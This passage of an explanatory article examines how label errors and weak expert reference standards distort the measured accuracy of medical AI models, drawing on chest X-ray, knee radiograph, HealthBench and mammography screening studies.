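A developer who trusted this test would choose the exact copy and reject the model that is right 95% of the time. A score higher than the reference's own accuracy is a warning sign, because a model can get one only if it shares more than half of its mistakes with the reference.

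When label errors affect models about equally, comparisons between them are fairly safe. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests how well language models understand the time and memory that programs need, and some of its labels have an error rate of about 16%. When two models are compared on the same questions, both are scored against the same wrong labels, so much of the effect cancels out. Treating the errors as separate for each model would overstate the uncertainty about the gap between them by a factor of two to three.

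Developers who correct their training labels may not be able to tell whether the correction helped if the test labels contain the same errors. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes removing suspect labels from the training data of a model that predicts which apps will disappear from Google's store. Removing them never improved the model's performance on the 261,155 test apps. The suspect labels were few, and some belonged to difficult cases the model needed to learn from, but the uncorrected test labels could also have hidden an improvement.

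Mistakes in the reference matter even more when a disease is rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi et al., 2025) simulates evaluations whose labels come from a language model that reads radiology reports. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the labels identify all of them but also wrongly include 10% of the healthy patients, for a total of 1,900 positive labels. A perfect model identifies only the 1,000 who are ill, so its measured sensitivity is 53%, even though the labels are right for 91% of all patients. If 3,000 patients have the disease, the perfect model's measured sensitivity is 81%.

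### A model that was more accurate than the experts' vote

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, could measure this problem with real doctors because they had better evidence than the doctors' opinions. They collected 100 chest radiographs, 50 from patients whose lung cancer a pathologist had confirmed and 50 from people with no abnormality on a CT scan, which shows far more detail than a radiograph.

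Ten experts read the radiographs, and the researchers used a majority vote of seven of them as an alternative reference standard. The vote was correct for 84.3% of the radiographs. It raised no false alarms but missed nearly a third of the cancers. Ten other radiologists then read the same radiographs, first alone and later with a commercial AI model.

| Accuracy | Against pathology and CT | Against the experts' vote |
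|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 80.3% | 86.5% |
| Radiologists with the model | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Model alone | 91.0% | 88.6% |

The model was 10.7 points more accurate than the radiologists, but only 2.1 points more accurate when measured against the vote. Measuring against the vote also reduced the apparent benefit of using the model from 4.6 points to 0.5.

Scoring against the vote favoured the radiologists because they tended to miss the same cancers as the experts. The formula for shared mistakes implies that the radiologists and the vote were both wrong on about 11% of the radiographs, compared with about 7% for the model and the vote. A consensus reached by three experts through discussion was not a better standard, as it was right only 79.2% of the time. Latent class analysis of all ten experts' opinions did best, at 86.3%, but was still less accurate than the model.

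A weaker reference standard can also make a model look better if it leaves out the hard cases. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* reports that one model had an AUC of 0.77 against a reference standard based mainly on CT scans. The AUC rose to 0.87 when only abnormalities that radiologists could clearly see on the radiographs counted as positive, which reduced the number of positive cases from 618 to 227.

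### Two radiologists check the public labels

Many medical AI models learn from large public collections of chest X-rays, and researchers often test them on labels from the same collections. Two of the largest, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, together contain about 600,000 images. Their labels come from a program that searches radiologists' reports for mentions of each disease.

For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. The table gives the share of labels each radiologist agreed with.

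| Label | MIMIC-CXR, first and second radiologist | CheXpert, first and second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All 120 images | 51.7%, 59.1% | 49.3%, 50.0% |

The sample gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, so these totals are not error rates for the whole collections. If the six labels were as common in the sample as in the data Rafferty and Rajan used to train their own models, the radiologists would have agreed with about 69% and 73% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and 55% and 57% in CheXpert. The lung cancer figures also understate the accuracy of the original labels, because the original label was "lung lesion" and Rafferty and Rajan chose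 to treat it as cancer.

The original reports suggest that the radiologists were usually right. Where at least one of them rejected a label, the report supported the radiologists' view in 61 cases from MIMIC-CXR and the label in eight. For CheXpert, the counts were 64 and five. The program often misread statements that a finding was absent. For example, it labelled an image as pneumonia when the report read "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

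Some labels would remain in dispute even if the reports were read more accurately. The radiologists disagreed with each other about 20% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and 19% in CheXpert, usually because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal on the X-ray or couldn't make out the disease.

When a denial of disease is misread as a diagnosis, the image probably shows little sign of the error, so a model can't easily learn to copy it. The error then mainly lowers good models' scores. If the radiologists were right about the labels, a perfect model would appear to miss more than half of the cases labeled pneumonia.

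### AI help for students reading knee radiographs

A model trained on a dataset's labels can have an advantage when researchers use the same labels to test whether it helps people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee radiographs. Each student did the task twice, at least 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI classifier. The classifier was trained on a public repository's labels, and the researchers chose the images so that its answers matched those labels on exactly 35 of the 50.

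The classifier raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository's labels. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the 50 images without seeing the labels, and discussed their disagreements. They graded 23 of the images as doubtful. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against the panel's grades.

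The table gives the odds ratio, which is above 1 if the students were more likely to be right with the classifier. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large.

| How the researchers scored the answers | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Repository's labels, all 50 images | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository's labels, the 23 doubtful images | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Repository's labels, the 27 clear images | 1.14 | 0.087 |
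| Panel's grades, the 27 clear images | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel's grades, doubtful images counted as healthy | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel's grades, doubtful images counted as diseased | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The two standards give almost the same result on the 27 clear images. Most of the apparent benefit came from the doubtful images, where the classifier steered students towards the repository's answer. The students improved if the repository was right about those knees, but if no one can tell from the radiograph, they mainly learned to match the way the repository's images were labelled.

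The study can't show which standard is better. The panel's three members agreed only slightly before their discussion (kappa 0.18 on the full scale) and tended to give higher grades than the repository. The null result is also less certain than it looks. Of the 27 clear images, 21 showed disease, so a student who always answered "yes" would have scored 77.8%. When diseased and healthy knees count equally, the classifier's benefit on these images is 4.6 points, though this estimate depends heavily on only six healthy knees. Two of the researchers' secondary tests also found a small benefit.

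In Huh and colleagues' study, the experts' vote shared many of the unaided radiologists' mistakes, which hid the benefit of AI. Here, the repository's labels had shaped the classifier, so they probably exaggerated its benefit.

### How much disagreement can be explained?

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice from chatbots, depends on physicians' judgements of whether a response meets a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

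Differences in strictness between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual cases and call most of the limit on agreement structural.

However, the 81.8% includes differences between good and bad responses that the physicians agreed about, so it is not the share of disagreement that nobody can explain. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement makes up roughly 60% of the variation in the judgements. So about a quarter of the 81.8% is not disagreement.

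Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for predictors of disagreement between physicians, and found few. The criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the disagreement, and medical specialty and the text of the case were of little use. The best predictor was missing information. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer, perhaps because they can agree that a response should admit this.

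These categories explain just 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical effect could be larger. If supplying the missing information reduced disagreement in those cases to 13.2%, the overall rate in this part of the data would fall from about 19% to 13%, or by nearly a third. This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, and the study didn't add that information to test this.

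No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest reflects stable differences of opinion. Some of it may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

More precise criteria may help physicians agree. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians' agreement averaged 0.904 on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.801 for applying evidence to a patient to 0.962 for calculations. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed at only 0.756 on a similar scale. But much of this gap may come from the method of comparison. The first benchmark compared each physician with a reference drawn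 from two others, and a fourth physician settled disagreements between those two. The Japanese physicians also agreed much better with their own adjudicated answers, at 0.858 and 0.898.

### Keeping the disagreement, and having to decide

Some researchers would rather keep disagreements between experts than settle them. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses plasma cells, the bone-marrow cells that doctors count to diagnose a blood cancer called multiple myeloma. The cells vary continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced specialists classify borderline ones differently. Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard their profession has never fully written down. Labeling the cell by majority vote then loses the information that it was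 borderline.

The alternative is a soft label, which records, for instance, that 60% of specialists called it a plasma cell. Borgohain and Mariathas also favour keeping all the opinions, because a test could then distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

This works well enough for training, since the SFT loss already leads a model to learn such shares. But a patient either starts chemotherapy or does not, so someone has to turn the shares into a decision. A test also needs a rule for what counts as a good answer. Baltay and colleagues had to exclude their 23 doubtful images or count them as healthy or diseased, and the choice changed their results. When they counted the images as healthy, most of the cases in which students wrongly followed the classifier were false alarms, but when they counted them as diseased, every such case was a missed disease.

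Soft labels don't avoid the problem of a weak reference either. In the earlier example, only 40% of graders notice a faint haemorrhage. If the test uses the SFT loss, a model that gives the haemorrhage a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.67, while a model that gives it 99% has a loss of 2.77. The second model is right, but its loss is higher because most graders missed the haemorrhage.

### Counting cancers

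Researchers can avoid depending on experts' opinions of an image by waiting to see what happens to the patient. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that did this, after randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them find suspicious areas.

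The main measure was interval cancers, which screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The rates of cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that covers the same trial.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
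| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had planned to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The difference amounted to 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

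The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If AI had found the extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The position paper describes this as unlikely to be the main explanation, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Further rounds of screening would provide better evidence, since they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI had mostly found dangerous cancers earlier.

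Even perfect reading would not prevent all interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no visible sign of cancer in 68.9% of the mammograms. If the same were true in Sweden, better reading could have prevented only about 0.55 of the 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so even a large improvement in reading would be hard to detect in a trial of this size.

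Outcomes also take time to measure. The trial began enrolling women in April 2021 and reported its interval cancers in January 2026. By then, developers may well have replaced the system it tested. Pathologists can be wrong too, but they rely on evidence other than the mammogram, so they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the radiologist or the model.

### Tasks with no outcome to count

For some tasks, no later outcome can show who was right. If specialists disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, the patient's later health may show whether the patient had myeloma, but not what to call that cell. Outcomes also can't show where the line between two grades of severity belongs when the grades are partly a convention.

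In other cases, treatment makes it hard to tell which diagnosis was right. If a doctor gives antibiotics to a child with a fever and the child recovers, the infection may have been bacterial, or a viral one that would have cleared up anyway.

Much written work has no clear outcome to judge it by. A hospital could count how many patients return after discharge, but readmission depends on far more than the discharge summary. Researchers therefore often measure how closely a model's summary matches a clinician's, which penalises the model for including something useful that the clinician left out. Whether a chatbot's advice was tactful or suitably cautious is also a matter of judgement.

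*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) recommends that researchers without a proper reference standard report agreement instead of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. If a model matched three specialists on 94% of cells, its developers would then report 94% agreement with those specialists, and could not claim that the other 6% were all mistakes by the model.
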